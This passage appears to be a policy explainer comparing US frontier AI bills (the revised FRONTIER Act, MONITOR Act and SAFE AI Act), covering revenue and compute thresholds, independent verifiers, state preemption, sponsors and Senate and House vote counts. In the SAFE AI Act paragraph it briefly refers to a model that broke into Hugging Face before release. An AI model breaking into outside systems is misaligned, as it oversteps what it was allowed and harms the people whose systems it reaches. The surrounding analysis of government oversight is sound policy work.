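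| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Frontier models | Independent verifiers | Wider incident reporting and audits; government can block dangerous models | Trahan's version, without her Republican co-author |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Independent verifiers | Government approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards; Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft; not yet introduced |

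The FRONTIER Act's original coverage test depends on money as well as compute. A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending is "very large" and needs a licensed verifier. A company that had spent $12 billion but earned $4 billion would publish a framework and hire an auditor, but would not need a licensed verifier. The Commerce Department would have to review these figures at least every two years and publish its reasons for raising or keeping them.

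The bill would therefore make public who is covered, but PolicyRisk reports that it would exempt the verifiers' assessments from freedom-of-information requests. De Mooy recommends a similar division between public and confidential information, except that she would also make public how each review ended.

Trahan wrote the original bill with Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could get a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan began to rework the bill. Broadband Breakfast explains that the original would have stopped states from adding new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties, whereas the version she summarized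 on 19 November would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, the SAFE AI Act, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act, and consider SAFE the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the bill would cover the kind of model that broke into Hugging Face. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. That would give CAISI, a small testing body, far more power than it has ever had, which is another reason for Congress to settle its funding and independence first.

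Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, sponsor the draft. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Those emergency powers would start almost at once, unlike most of the bill. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

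Schiff's bill, MONITOR, goes furthest towards licensing. Private organizations would test the models, but the government would decide whether to approve them. Gottheimer's bill comes closest to the June order, with the same agency and the same first 30 days, but it would make the review compulsory and extend it to other weapons. Gottheimer introduced it with a Republican, Mike Lawler of New York.

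None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form before this Congress ends in early January, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any that fail. Democrats will then control both houses, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. As Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. If every Democrat voted for mandatory review, they would need four Republican senators to send a bill to Trump. To override his veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republicans in the House.
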